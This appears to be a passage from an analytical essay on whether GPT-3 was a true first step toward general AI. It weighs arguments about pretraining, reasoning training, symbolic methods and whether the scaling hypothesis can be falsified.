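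The first premise describes some proponents better than others. Patel told Chollet in June 2024, three months before o1, that many believers in scaling already expected to need reinforcement learning and more computation when a model answers. Aschenbrenner wrote about "unhobbling" the same month. These proponents did not invent the additions afterwards to save a failed theory. But essays on scaling from 2020 emphasized size, data and compute, so the premise fairly describes the simplest version of the claim.

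The second premise looks much weaker now than it did in 2025, because the recent fall in OpenAI's loss came from pretraining. The third is well supported for 2024 and 2025. OpenAI's o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o on Epoch's index, although the two had roughly equal pretraining losses. The evidence is less clear for 2026, because OpenAI attributes Astra to work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment together.

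Proponents can answer with premises of their own:

1. Developers apply each of these additions to a network that has already learned to predict text.
2. The additions would achieve very little without that network.
3. A better pretrained network gets more out of them.

They conclude that the additions extend the original approach, and that GPT-3 was therefore a true first step.

Arithmetic supports their second premise. Reinforcement learning can reward a correct solution only if the model sometimes produces one. An untrained network picks tokens, or pieces of text, more or less at random. If it chooses from 100,000 possible tokens and the solution is ten tokens long, its chance of writing that solution is one in 10^50. Without pretraining, which makes correct solutions common enough to find, reasoning training would have nothing to reward.

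This doesn't hold for every task. CompressARC solved a fifth of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles with no pretraining. But no comparable program has written a proof or rewritten a large piece of software. Khatri and colleagues' results support the third premise, because reasoning training could reach a higher level of performance with a larger model.

Even if all the proponents' premises are true, their conclusion does not quite follow, because pretraining could be necessary without being the start of a continuous path to the goal. The Wright brothers' airplane needed a gasoline engine, and engineers had learned to build good ones partly by making cars. Cars were a step toward flight in that they supplied a necessary part, but making cars faster would never have produced an airplane.

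The same disagreement came up in Chollet's interview with Patel. Patel reported the view that adaptation at the time of answering was fairly simple to add to a large model. Chollet replied, "It is everything." His evidence was Jack Cole's small language model, which adjusted its parameters on each new puzzle. It solved about 35% of ARC-AGI-1 with this adjustment and 1% or 2% without it.

Cole's model had already trained on millions of generated puzzles before adapting, so we can't credit adaptation with nearly all of the gain, even though those numbers seem to suggest it. When two ingredients each do little alone, we can't divide the credit between them, any more than we can calculate how much of a rectangle's area comes from its width. Chollet was right that pretraining alone was not enough for these puzzles. But o1 came out that September, so Patel's believers were also right that the addition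 could arrive quickly.

Marcus thinks the same kind of evidence proves him right. In 2022 he argued that AI would very likely need to return to manipulating symbols, which are codes that stand for things and that a program processes by rules, as in algebra. He found it "extraordinarily vindicating" that Astra builds symbolic models of the games it plays. With a harness that let it run code, Astra wrote its own tools, including a maze solver for one game and a program that predicted the guards' movements.

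If symbols only have to appear somewhere in the system, Marcus's prediction has come true. But he also championed hybrid designs, in which engineers combine networks with symbolic parts, and in 2025 he suggested building in basic concepts such as space and causality. Astra, however, invented its notation without being told to. In Nautilus in 2022, Marcus had doubted that intelligent behavior would emerge from large amounts of data and deep learning alone. The prediction is therefore undecided, especially as OpenAI has published little about how Astra works. Marcus says the key question is how robust the ability is.

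The history of translation suggests judging whether an earlier method was a first step by what the successful method kept from it. Neural translation kept almost nothing of the hand-written dictionaries and grammars of the 1950s, so they were not a first step toward it. OpenAI's and Anthropic's current systems still begin, as GPT-3 did, with a large network that learns to predict text. By that standard, GPT-3 has a much better claim to be a first step than the translation programs Bar-Hillel criticized.

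The answer still depends on how broadly people define the approach:

| What the approach includes | What GPT-3 was | State of the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Only pretraining larger networks on more text | The first step, if larger base models can reach the goal | Doing badly: base models still fail most ARC-AGI-1 puzzles |
| Pretraining, reasoning training and test-time compute | An early step, with o1 as a later one | Strong in mathematics, undecided in office work |
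| Anything built around a language model, including harnesses and proof checkers | A component of a larger system | Hard to refute, since any fix can count as part of the approach |

The narrowest definition favors skeptics, because hardly anyone now tries to reach the goal by pretraining alone. The broadest makes the proponents' claim almost empty, because an approach that includes every successful addition can't fail. Skeptics can make the opposite mistake by counting every successful addition as a new method, so that scaling can never succeed. The middle definition describes what the leading developers were doing in 2026, and the proponents' claim could still prove false under it.

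### Can anyone test the scaling hypothesis?

In *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, the philosophers Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024) found a similar problem in the claim that models become more intelligent as developers use more compute. They split the claim into weak and strong versions.

The weak version is that a model's loss on new text falls as a power law of the compute used in training. This is easy to test by checking whether the loss follows the curve. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin call it uninteresting on its own rather than false, since people care about loss only because they expect a lower loss to bring new abilities.

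Under the proposed test, the weak version fails if loss stops falling. This is slightly harder to apply than it sounds, because the formulas with a floor predict that loss will eventually level off. Two fits to the same experiments put that floor at 1.69 and 1.82, so a curve that flattened between those values could count as a failure or a success, depending on which fit is used, unless the test states the floor in advance.

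The strong version of the scaling hypothesis is that new cognitive abilities emerge unexpectedly as the loss falls. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin argue that nobody can refute this in its current form, because it leaves open which abilities will appear and when. If a model lacks an ability, a proponent can always answer that a larger one will have it.

Rushing and Gomez-Lavin trace the link between the two versions to what they call the compression hypothesis. A model can't memorize everything it reads, so to predict new text well it has to find compact patterns, and the best patterns may amount to a simulation of whatever produced the text. For example, a network can predict the transcript of a board game more easily if it keeps track of the board. Researchers found that a network trained on Othello moves represented the positions of the pieces internally, and that this representation affected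 which moves it chose. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin accept such results as evidence that models sometimes build simulations, but not that a lower loss generally produces them.

Intelligence is also hard to measure in language models. Tests of human intelligence are useful because people who do well on one usually do well on others, which suggests that the scores have a common cause. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin dismiss the IQ scores that journalists had reported for GPT-4 (150) and Claude 3 (100) as meaningless, because the models' answers do not show this pattern of correlations. Researchers can at least design tests for apes around the problems the animals evolved to solve, such as guessing what a rival knows, but no one has a comparable account of what a language model's intelligence is for.

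Epoch's index addresses part of this objection, since a single ability score reproduces models' results on many benchmarks fairly well. The index does not show that the score measures the same thing in a model as it would in a person.

The skeptics' argument against the strong version depends on including unpredictability in the definition. A proponent can drop that requirement and make exact predictions instead. These could build on Du and colleagues' finding that MMLU scores begin to rise once a model's loss falls below a certain level, since someone could name the threshold for a new test before training the next model. Kwa and colleagues' projection that models would automate month-long software tasks within five years sets a deadline, but it extends a trend over time without estimating the compute required.

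Rushing and Gomez-Lavin recommend that researchers register predictions before an experiment and use several kinds of scoring, so that a jump caused by all-or-nothing marking isn't mistaken for a new ability. Skeptics would have to register predictions too, since "scaling will run out" is no easier to refute than "a larger model will manage it."

Marcus and the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage have done so for AI in general. At the end of 2024 they bet on whether AI would be able to do most of ten named tasks by the end of 2027, including turning published proofs into a form that a computer can check. In September 2026, Marcus wrote that, as far as he knew, no AI had done any of them. The result will be a fair test of both men's forecasts, but it can't settle the scaling hypothesis, because the bet allows any kind of AI.
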